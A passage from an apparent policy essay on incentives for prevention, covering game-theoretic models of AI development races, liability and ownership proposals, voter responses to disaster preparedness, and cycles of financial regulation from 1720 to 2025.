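With a 20% risk, firm A does better by racing whatever firm B does. It gets $72 billion instead of $50 billion if B is careful, and $32 billion instead of $8 billion if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get $32 billion, although both would prefer the $50 billion they would get by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a firm that knew its rival was being careful would still gain by racing. A solution has to make racing less profitable than being careful, for example through a fine of more than $24 billion.

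With a 50% risk, A does best by copying B, so this is a coordination game. If each firm expects the other to race, both will race. But if inspectors can convince each firm that the other is being careful, neither has a reason to race.

With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the risk exceeds about 44%, and above 80% each firm does best by being careful whatever the other does. The thresholds are this high because the firms count only their own profits. If a firm that raced alone stood to lose another $100 billion in damages after a disaster, the first threshold would fall to about 21%. Liability can therefore discourage racing even when it covers only a small part of the harm.

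Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more realistic model, in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or slow down together, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety research almost keeps pace with the firms.

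Firms may also prefer racing to mutual caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two consistently safe players can expect 59 points each. Two consistently unsafe players get 68 points each, minus whatever they lose to accidents, so they are better off racing unless the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. Real firms in that position would have no reason to seek an agreement, even if the public needed one.

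*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the original model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Each team's "enmity" measures how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

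If two teams have an enmity of 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams reduce their enmity to 0.5, the chance falls to zero. If their enmity stays at 1 but they can see their own and each other's capabilities, it rises to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front.

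This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so a firm that can see its rival pulling ahead can respond before the lead grows. Their model is closer to how AI companies behave over several years, and it gives a good reason to disclose capabilities, particularly if the companies can also verify each other's precautions.

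### Races between states

States may care even more about falling behind, because a dominant rival could threaten their independence. Suppose a state that races alone gets 100 and its rival gets nothing.

| What the states do | 20% risk from each state that races | 60% risk from each state that races |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only A races | A gets 80, B gets 0 | A gets 40, B gets 0 |
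| Both race | 32 each | 8 each |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 50% and a coordination game when it is higher. Unlike the firms, a state never does better by being careful while its rival races, even if the risk is 99%. Leaders who consider defeat as bad as catastrophe will therefore always need some assurance that the other side will be careful too.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma because they value relative capability over absolute safety. In its formula, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. But the formula leaves out the possibility of a disaster that destroys both states, and fear of such a disaster could turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Whether verification would be enough depends largely on how likely leaders think such a disaster is.

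Firms in a prisoner's dilemma have an advantage over states because their government can fine them. States have no government above them, so a democracy that ends the race between its own firms may still be in a race with other countries.

### Two opposed diagnoses

One market-liberal response is that risk should be priced better, without officials telling firms how to work. Weil comes close to this position, arguing that agencies understand the most advanced AI less well than the companies building it, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. A rule can make firms adopt a known precaution, but it rarely makes them look for a new one. Strict liability does, because a firm that finds a cheaper way to prevent harm keeps the savings and gains an advantage over its competitors.

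This argument is persuasive for harms that a firm can pay for. For larger harms, Weil's proposal depends on considerable government action. He wants legislatures to impose strict liability and punitive damages, and to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its system. This requirement would work much like a licence, except that an insurer would make the decision instead of an official. Weil also accepts that international races may require treaties, and that the free release of powerful models may require direct regulation.

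In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy organised around growth cannot be expected to produce safe AI, because competition, profit and speed push AI companies away from safety. They belong to the post-growth school, which thinks wealthy countries should pursue human well-being within environmental limits instead of economic growth. They propose caps on energy and computing power, taxes on environmental damage, and a preference for AI tools over systems that act on their own. They would also govern AI as a commons, a resource that many public bodies and communities manage together, and convert the leading companies into non-profits or place them under national or international ownership.

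They also fear that people would train AI to pursue endless growth. This is the weakest part of their case, since a car company that seeks profit does not build cars that seek profit. Their point about incentives is much stronger, and their reforms could help in the game between firms. If new ownership rules reduced the share of a firm that races alone from $90 billion to $55 billion, each firm would do better by being careful whatever the other did, even with a 20% risk.

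But people at a non-profit can still want to beat its rivals. Trout recalls that when the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm tried to remove Altman as chief executive, employees made a credible threat to leave. Public ownership might also turn a race between companies into a race between governments. O'Neill and colleagues favour international development, perhaps in a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, but they say little about how rival governments would trust one another enough to build it.

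They also have to answer the old objection that planners can't process enough information to replace markets. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost any intellectual task) might remove this obstacle. That may be true eventually, but it can't help a society that needs the new economy before it can develop such AI safely.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that a post-growth economy would build safer AI but don't test the claim, and nobody has tried Weil's full scheme. Both programmes would require legislators to impose large costs on a powerful industry before a catastrophe, and voters to keep supporting those legislators even if none occurred.

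## What voting data and survey experiments show about prevention

If successful prevention is hard to see, voters should rarely reward it, and American election results fit that prediction. But in surveys, most Americans say they would rather prevent disasters than pay for the damage afterwards.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Their data cover the 3,141 counties of the United States, apart from those in Alaska. They counted money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, as relief, and money spent beforehand, such as funds for flood control or earthquake planning, as preparedness. For each election, they added up three years of spending in a county and checked how the president's party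 did there. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings, so a county's lasting loyalty to one party could not distort the result.

Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no measurable effect. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote.

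Yet preparedness saved far more money than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending saved about $49.4 million, or more than $7 for every dollar. Flood defences also last longer than one cycle. After allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

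These figures are averages for projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Given the margin of error, the saving within one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

Federal spending, like voters, favored disaster relief over preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Voters may not have been the only cause. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the response to Hurricane Andrew and the Loma Prieta earthquake had focused on failures to help victims, which pushed the agency towards relief.

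Healy and Malhotra list five reasons why voters might reward relief but not preparedness. Their data let them test some of these better than others.

| Possible reason | What Healy and Malhotra checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer money paid to them personally to shared benefits | Payments to individuals, separately from shared relief such as debris removal | Only payments to individuals won votes |
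| Voters want benefits straight away | Spending in the last year before the election | Much the same as over three years |
| Voters can't tell which president deserves the credit | Projects that began and ended within one presidential term | Still no votes |
| Voters don't notice preparedness, perhaps because the media ignore it | Larger projects, but not news coverage | Larger projects won no votes either; the role of the media is unknown |
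| Voters can't know how bad the disaster would have been without the project | No direct test | Unknown |

Voters may have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than disaster relief in general, which complicates the idea that they are shortsighted. Clearing debris is also relief, but it won no more votes than building a levee. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded those payments too.

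Voters sometimes pay to prevent a disaster, particularly after seeing one elsewhere. In January 2005, experts called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the work would not directly protect that county.

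In New Orleans, interest in prevention seems to have faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The drop is striking, although asking for one concern instead of two priorities exaggerates it, and two years of repairs may have reassured people.

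### Most Americans say they want prevention

Healy and Malhotra based their conclusion that "voters seem interested only in the cure" on how people voted, without measuring what people wanted. Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They defined relief as spending after a disaster and prevention as spending before one, and warned respondents that more spending might require higher taxes.

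In 2021, 69% of respondents wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters, people with little trust in government and people who saw no need to rely on experts also favoured prevention. These groups were less willing to pay for it, with only around half of each wanting the government to spend more on prevention. Support for more relief spending was generally even lower.

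In a voting experiment in the same survey, each respondent considered four versions of a governor running for re-election. One had increased spending on prevention and another had declined to, and the other two had made the same choices about relief. Respondents read that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to do so. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

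People often invent opinions to satisfy an interviewer, so the researchers looked for signs that these opinions were real. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. The researchers also tested whether arguments changed people's minds. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among respondents who had read only the reasons for it, and 0.72 among those who had also read the reasons for relief. Support for prioritising relief fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

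The 2021 survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people were thinking about prevention. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice the drop in support for relief spending, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention.

Respondents in the governor experiment did not have to pay the taxes, so the researchers also searched for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters. They found 12 between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine of the 11, or 82%. Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them at general elections. This is weak evidence that prevention is unusually popular, because one more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%. Legislators also tend to hold these votes when they expect to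 win, sometimes just after a disaster. But the results show that voters will approve specific projects with a stated cost, including $800 million for flood mitigation in Texas.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino asked a national sample to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave preparation 48%, a far larger share than the federal government gives it. They also asked about a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage if a flood came. More than 60% of respondents would spend between $2 million and $14 million on it. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain mass opposition to investing in preparedness, but *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* treats the same answers as evidence of mass support.

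The second reading is more convincing. If a dam would prevent $20 million of damage from a single flood, it is worth building for $14 million only if the chance of that flood is above 70%, but for $2 million if the chance is above 10%. People who would pay some of these prices but not others may be weighing the odds sensibly rather than opposing prevention.

### Why voters may not reward what they want

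Both sets of findings can be true if voters rarely hear about prevention. In the governor experiment, every respondent knew what the governor had spent. In a real election, most voters have probably heard about emergency payments after a flood, but few could say how much their state spent on drainage.

In the experiment, relief spending raised a governor's support by 1.5 points and prevention spending raised it by 9.9 points. Suppose 60% of voters hear about the relief spending, 5% hear about the prevention spending, and each affects only the voters who hear about it. The governor then gains 0.9 points from relief (60% of 1.5) but only 0.5 points from prevention (5% of 9.9). A politician looking at those election results would conclude that voters prefer relief, though the voters who know about both prefer prevention by a wide margin.

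Politicians do seem to make this mistake. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* cites work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. The legislators also gave more weight to support for relief. When Anderson and colleagues told people what their state was spending, the average respondent wanted about six times as much for both purposes. Legislators who think prevention is unpopular have no reason to advertise it, and voters can't reward spending they don't hear about, so the mistake may sustain itself.

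News coverage could make officials more willing to fund prevention. Mullin and Hansen (2022) told some local officials, selected at random, that a local newspaper had reported on an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

Governments may also be able to make prevention visible through their own efforts. In the late 1990s, the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and community leaders into the planning. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February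 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage.

Poor information cannot be the whole explanation. Flood victims who need money will lobby harder than people a levee might one day protect, so even a well-informed legislator may hear mostly about relief. Agencies may also fail to carry out preventive measures that everyone supports. But it is easier to tell voters about a levee than to make them care about floods, so these findings are more encouraging than the election results alone.

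### Governments avoid tightening credit before elections

A levee takes little from voters apart from the taxes that pay for it. Many other forms of prevention stop people from doing what they want to do. Limits on household borrowing are a good example because they are most useful in a boom, when borrowers and banks are both doing well.

Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, studied macroprudential rules before 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. These rules are meant to protect the financial system as a whole. For example, a regulator can require banks to fund a larger share of mortgages or consumer loans with shareholders' money. This better protects banks against losses but can make these loans harder to get.

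Müller scored each quarter's changes to these requirements from −3 to 3, with positive scores for tightening. The average was only 0.011 because regulators seldom changed the requirements. In the quarter before an election, the score was 0.020 lower, more than cancelling the average tightening. The gap was 0.029 after controlling for economic and banking conditions, and 0.041 when Müller compared quarters within the same country and year.

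These gaps equal about 11%, 16% and 23% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the score normally varies. Müller describes the first gap as 11% of the variation in policy, but elections account for a much smaller share, partly because pre-election quarters make up only about 6% of the sample.

Regulators mostly held back new restrictions rather than loosening existing rules. They never tightened these requirements in the quarter before an election. Such changes are rare, so chance alone would have put only about three in those quarters. Müller therefore repeated the analysis with 1,000 sets of made-up election dates, and fewer than 1% of them produced an equally strong result. Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, later reran the calculations behind the published version of Müller's paper and reproduced them in full. That makes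 errors in the calculations unlikely, but it can't prove that elections caused the pattern.

The pre-election effect was more than twice as large when credit was growing unusually fast, so regulators held back when the rules were most needed. The effect was also concentrated before close elections, at 0.053 compared with 0.005 before elections won comfortably. Müller found no clear sign that regulators caught up afterwards, although the data are too limited to show that the delay was permanent.

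On this evidence, voters are a better explanation for the effect than bank lobbying. The effect was strongest for rules on mortgages and consumer loans, which directly affect households, and weak for general capital requirements, which banks also dislike. It was no stronger where a few banks dominated the market or where more banks had former politicians on their boards. These are rough measures of influence, though, and they don't rule out that banks oppose the rules just as hard all year round.

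A common solution is to give such decisions to officials whom politicians can't easily dismiss. Müller found that independent central banks protected interest rates from election pressure. But where central banks controlled the lending limits, more independence made no clear difference, possibly because limits on mortgages hurt an identifiable group of voters, while a higher interest rate affects almost everyone. The effect of elections on lending limits disappeared in countries where a financial stability committee could act rather than only advise. This suggests that an institution's design can matter as much as its independence, though other differences between the countries might explain the result.

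### Whose preferences policy follows

Even well-informed voters may not get the policies they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and the political scientist Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated the separate influence of people with average incomes, people with incomes near the top tenth, and organised interest groups.

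Affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence in this model. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The level of support among average citizens made hardly any difference once Gilens and Page had accounted for the other two groups.

But average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. If the government ignored average citizens, they should have lost more often.

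Enns (2015) made a related objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. Suppose 80% of the rich and 65% of the middle class support one proposal, while 45% of the rich and 30% of the middle class support another. Both proposals have more support among the rich, but both groups prefer the first, so a government that adopts only that one has followed the ranking of both groups. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens.

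These replies make it hard to defend the claim that average Americans have no influence. But they do not show that average Americans have as much influence as the rich, because a group can get what it wants merely by agreeing with someone more powerful. They deal mainly with differences between income groups, and do much less to weaken the finding about organised interests.

Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This finding attracted less argument, but it may be the most important result for restraining technology in advance. American institutions make new laws hard to pass, whoever wants them. This helps preserve existing safety laws, but restraining a new technology usually requires a new law.

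### Why floods may be a poor guide to new technology

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* concludes that the problem seems to lie with institutions, not voters. The surveys support this well for floods, storms and epidemics, but Müller's results suggest that this conclusion is too simple for prevention that takes something away from voters, such as a mortgage limit. Politicians who delay such a limit are responding to what they think voters will do, and they may be right. Müller cites Antoniades and Calomiris (2018), who found that American voters punished the president's party when mortgage credit shrank but did not reward it for a credit boom.

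Restrictions on a technology often resemble mortgage limits more than levees. They may deny customers a product or workers a job, and they threaten the profits of companies that can afford to campaign against them. Few companies make money from floods, and taxpayers who fund a levee give up a little money to avoid a larger loss and can otherwise live as before.

Familiarity with the hazard also matters, and most people know what a flood is and roughly how a levee stops one. The survey defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents could assume that the disaster was possible and that the money would help. With an unfamiliar technology, people often disagree about both points. Healy and Malhotra could estimate what preparedness was worth because the United States has many disasters every year. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an accident that has never happened,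 which makes it easier for opponents to call the precaution a waste.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* acknowledges that public opposition to climate policies can be strong when people notice what they would have to pay, and that climate change divides Americans by party. General support for prevention is therefore weak evidence that voters would support a specific restriction on AI, and polls about AI are better evidence. But the surveys do suggest that voters can value prevention, and politicians who assume otherwise may be misjudging them.

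## What three centuries of financial regulation show

The history of banking offers a good test of Runciman's view that recovering from crises makes democracies complacent.

### Ten booms and crashes since 1720

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) compared how governments treated finance before and after ten famous crashes. He started from the economists Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten biggest financial bubbles. He dropped the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, which did little economic damage, a French bubble that closely resembled the British one of 1720, and a government debt crisis. The list counted several booms of 2002–07 as one entry, from which he took Ireland, Spain and the United States as separate cases. He added the British crash of 1825, partly to have two major crises in a row from the same country.

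Dagher calls regulation pro-cyclical if it encourages lending and rising asset prices during a boom and restricts credit during the bust. Supervision is pro-cyclical if officials watch banks less closely in the boom and more closely afterwards. Neither definition implies that a particular change was a mistake.

Such a cycle could do harm both when the rules loosen and when they tighten. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders lose before its depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has $8 of capital and must hold capital worth at least 8% of its loans, so it can lend up to $100. During a boom the government halves the requirement to 4%, and the bank lends $200. If 5% of the loans go bad, the bank loses $10 and fails, whereas under the old rule it would have lost $5 and survived. If only 1% go bad, it loses $2 and survives with $6 of capital and $198 of loans. But if the government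 then restores the 8% rule, the bank must cut its lending to $75 when borrowers badly need credit.

The table summarises what Dagher found in each case.

| Crash | During the boom | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1720 | The South Sea Company bribed politicians, and Parliament restricted its rivals | Parliament kept those restrictions and limited speculative trading |
| Britain, 1825 | Parliament repealed the restrictions of 1720 | Parliament allowed larger banks with more capital |
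| United States, 1929 | Congress let national banks lend more on property and trade in bonds | Congress insured deposits and separated commercial from investment banking |
| Japan, 1990 | The government lifted old controls while its bank supervisors lost staff | A new regulator inspected banks more strictly, after years of delay |
| Sweden, early 1990s | The government removed limits on lending and interest rates | Officials tightened oversight but continued to free markets |
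| South Korea, 1997 | The government freed short-term foreign borrowing and relaxed controls on conglomerates | The legislature passed 13 financial reform bills |
| United States, 2000 | Congress made it harder for investors to sue over fraud | Congress tightened the rules on auditors |
| United States, 2007–08 | Congress and regulators left new financial products largely unsupervised | Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act |
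| Ireland, 2008 | The government favoured "light-touch" regulation and gave tax breaks for property | The central bank supervised banks more intrusively |
| Spain, 2008 | Regional politicians controlled both savings banks and building permission | Elected officials could no longer help run the savings banks |

Most of these governments praised free markets, but they also subsidised the boom. In Ireland, real house prices rose by about 190% between 1996 and 2006, while the government cut taxes on buying homes and gave tax relief to people who built homes to rent out. In the United States, the government had created two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to support mortgage lending, and it required them to devote a minimum share of their purchases to affordable housing. Officials raised that share from 30% in 1992 to 55% in 2007.

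Officials who saw the danger usually failed to prevent it. In early 1825, some British legislators wanted to enforce the Bubble Act, a 1720 law that required new companies with tradable shares to get Parliament's approval. Members who had invested in the new companies responded by getting the Act repealed in June. The panic followed late that year, and by the end of 1826 close to 10% of English banks had failed.

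Spain did a little better. Its central bank had expressed concern about house prices since 2003, and it made banks set money aside in good years to cover later loan losses, a policy known as dynamic provisioning. This precaution softened the early stages of the crash. But the reserves were too small to prevent the crisis, and in 2004 the prime minister rejected advice to cut the tax breaks that were encouraging the boom.

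Sweden fits the pattern least. In 1985 the government abolished its limits on bank lending, and credit surged. Office prices in Stockholm quadrupled between 1980 and 1990, and when they fell, banks lost about 12% of a year's national income. Dagher found little evidence that supervision had weakened during the boom or that private interests had dictated the reforms. The government and opposition then cooperated on the bank rescue, and Sweden did not overhaul its regulations afterwards.

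He suggests that strong institutions and low corruption may have protected Sweden from the cycle, but they evidently did not prevent the crash. An honest government removed old controls for respectable reasons, and the banks still lent recklessly. Sweden was also trying to keep a fixed exchange rate that its other policies undermined, so regulation explains only part of its crisis.

The main weakness of Dagher's study is that he chose famous crashes and left out booms that ended quietly, so he cannot say how often governments loosen the rules without a disaster. Many rich countries deregulated their financial markets in the 1980s, so a researcher who picked one at random would probably have found deregulation before whatever happened next. *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) cites an earlier finding that liberalisation preceded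 about 70% of banking crises. That figure has the same problem, because it leaves out the liberalisations that no crisis followed.

A crash also affects what historians know about the boom before it. Parliaments open inquiries after banks fail, and the inquiries uncover bribes that might have stayed secret in a country whose boom ended gradually.

Dagher also had to rely on other people's histories to judge whether supervision was strict, because numbers are a poor guide. The US numbers support his account. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, stopped growing in real terms during the boom of the late 1990s and rose sharply after the crash. But in Ireland, spending on central bank staff rose throughout the boom, while the government openly told regulators to interfere less.

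### The United States from the Depression to 2008

In a July 2025 speech, *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, traced the cycle through a single country (Barr, 2025). He had a stake in the subject, having helped to draft the Dodd-Frank Act as a Treasury official and served as the Federal Reserve's chief bank supervisor until that February. His definition of weakening regulation includes both repealing rules and failing to update them as finance changes. The second part is so broad that it could apply to almost any crisis, because finance is always changing. His cases are more persuasive where he can name what changed.

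In the 1920s, US banks began to lend on property and deal in securities, but regulators did not raise capital requirements to match. About 9,000 of the 23,000 banks then failed, and depositors had no federal insurance. Barr cites research by Kris Mitchener showing that fewer banks failed in states with stricter regulation, such as higher capital requirements. Comparing states gives better evidence than the national history does, because it includes places with strict regulation and banks in every state went through the same depression. However, the stricter states may also have differed in other ways.

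Congress responded by insuring deposits, separating commercial from investment banking in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, and creating the SEC. It also capped the interest on deposits so that banks would not seek risky profits to fund higher rates. The financial system was then calm for decades.

The interest cap became a problem when inflation pushed up interest rates around 1980. Savings and loan associations had funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice, and savers moved their money to funds that paid more. Congress removed the cap so that the associations could compete, but they then had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages still earned the old rates. For example, an association that earned 7% on its mortgages and paid 10% on its deposits lost $3 a year on every $100.

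Congress and the states then let the associations enter riskier businesses, and regulators lowered their capital requirements, hoping they would grow out of trouble. Many kept lending while insolvent. By 1989 fewer than 3,000 of almost 4,000 associations remained, and more than 500 of those were insolvent. The cleanup lasted until the mid-1990s and cost $160 billion, about 5% of a year's national income at the time.

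This episode only partly fits the idea of a regulatory cycle. Some of the loosening encouraged a property boom, but much of it was meant to avoid admitting losses that had already happened. Politicians had a good reason to delay, because closing hundreds of local lenders would have been painful immediately, while the cost of keeping them open came later. Congress tightened the rules again after the bust.

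Two laws then widened the gap between finance and its regulators. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 repealed the part of Glass-Steagall that had kept banks, securities firms and insurers apart. According to Barr, the act let companies enter every kind of financial business without rules to match the risks, and left investment banks and large insurers outside its framework. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted most privately traded derivatives from oversight. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

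Dagher traces the second law to a warning in the late 1990s from Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, that nobody was supervising these contracts. She suggested asking the public for comments, but Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt all opposed her. She resigned in 1999, and the industry, alarmed by the prospect of regulation, lobbied successfully for a law that ruled it out. Greenspan and others later said the exemption had contributed to the crisis. This is a rare documented case of a regulator trying to control a new kind of product before it caused serious harm, and it left regulators with less power to do so than they had before.

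Several states had also passed laws against predatory mortgage lending, but two federal regulators, in 1996 and 2004, exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage rules. Lawyers call this kind of federal override preemption. Lending standards fell, house prices roughly doubled between 1997 and 2006, and banks and investors around the world bought securities made from the mortgages. When borrowers stopped paying, the financial system nearly collapsed.

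### From Dodd-Frank to the next loosening

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest overhaul of American financial rules since the 1930s. It increased capital requirements, made large banks prove each year that they could survive a severe recession, and created an agency to protect borrowers. The Act ran to about 2,300 pages and left most of the details to regulators, who had to write 390 rules. Dagher reports that by the end of 2015 they had finished 267 and had not yet proposed 83.

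Opponents began campaigning to repeal the Act before its rules existed. Mitt Romney promised repeal in his 2012 presidential campaign, when polls still showed that more people supported financial regulation than opposed it. Support fell as the economy recovered. In February 2017, days after the Dow Jones share index first passed 20,000, President Trump signed an order he presented as the first step towards dismantling the Act.

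Congress passed a more modest law in 2018. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) observe in *Regulatory Cycles* that the law appeared to be meant for small banks but gave some relief to all except the largest. It raised the asset threshold at which the strictest rules automatically apply from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, fell between the old and new thresholds. It failed in March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and two other banks with more than $100 billion in assets had failed by early May.

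A Federal Reserve review that Barr led blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also timid supervisors and the looser rules. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because it lost money on safe long-term bonds when interest rates rose, and the official stress tests of the period focused on recessions in which rates fall.

In July 2023, after that year's bank failures, US regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against the plan. In September 2024, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a version that would raise them by about 9%, but it had not become a rule when he left that post in February 2025. That November, regulators eased a different capital requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026.

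This contrast with 2010 is consistent with World Bank surveys of national regulators from 2001 to 2011, in which Dagher found that the more a banking crisis had drained the public finances, the more the country tightened its rules afterwards. In 2023 the government protected all the depositors of the failed banks, and there was no recession. Few voters lost anything, so politicians were under little pressure to act. This weakens the hope that near misses will teach governments to prevent catastrophes.

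### Why the rules loosen in good times

The simplest explanation is that officials reason correctly from a quiet period, without being corrupt or foolish. Suppose they think their banking system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% annual chance of a crisis. The probability of twenty quiet years is only about 12% if the annual chance is 10%, compared with the 82% calculated earlier for a 1% chance. After twenty quiet years, they should therefore put the probability that they have the dangerous system at 12/(12 + 82), or about 13%. Loosening the rules then looks sensible, but it may be a terrible mistake because the system could still be the dangerous one.

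Dagher calls this the sentiment hypothesis. American surveys fit it fairly well, since confidence in banks peaked near the height of the booms of the late 1990s and the mid-2000s and fell sharply after the crash of 2008. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the rules may have kept the twenty quiet years quiet, in which case officials can learn very little from those years about what would happen without the rules.

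Barr adds that people forget unpleasant experiences, that banks lobby most effectively when the last crisis is long past, and that business moves to where the rules do not apply. Regulators are also reluctant to obstruct inventions that may be useful.

Almasi and colleagues offer a less obvious explanation, in which elections exaggerate swings in public opinion. In their model, a politician decides how much of the banks' money can go into risky investments. Suppose banks have $10 of capital for every $100 of assets. If the risky investments would lose 20% in a recession, banks can safely put $50 into them, since their capital would cover the $10 loss. If the investments would lose 40%, the safe amount is $25. Competent politicians know whether the loss would be 20% or 40%, while incompetent ones know only how likely the public thinks each is. Voters can't tell which politicians are competent.

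Now suppose the public is optimistic, and the true figure is indeed 20%. Both kinds of politician would otherwise choose a limit of $50, so voters could not tell them apart. A competent politician who wants to be re-elected can stand out by allowing $60. She knows that a recession would then cost the banks $12 and leave a hole of $2, which she may accept. An incompetent politician worries that the loss could be 40%, which would leave a hole of $14, so he is more reluctant to copy her. Voters who understand this take the higher limit as proof of her competence.

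After a crash, the same reasoning works in reverse. If the public is pessimistic and the true loss is 40%, the competent politician sets the limit below $25 to show that she understands the danger, and the economy loses investment that would have been safe. The better-informed politician therefore overshoots in both directions, even when nobody has lobbied.

The effect depends on how much politicians gain from looking competent. If a reputation for competence were enough to win almost any election, incompetent politicians would copy even an extreme policy, and it would no longer signal competence. In a polarised country, many people vote for their party regardless, so incompetent politicians have less reason to copy the policy and the signal works. Politicians who care mainly about the public good have little reason to signal their competence. Almasi and colleagues think this may be why the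 Nordic countries, where corruption is low, had milder regulatory cycles.

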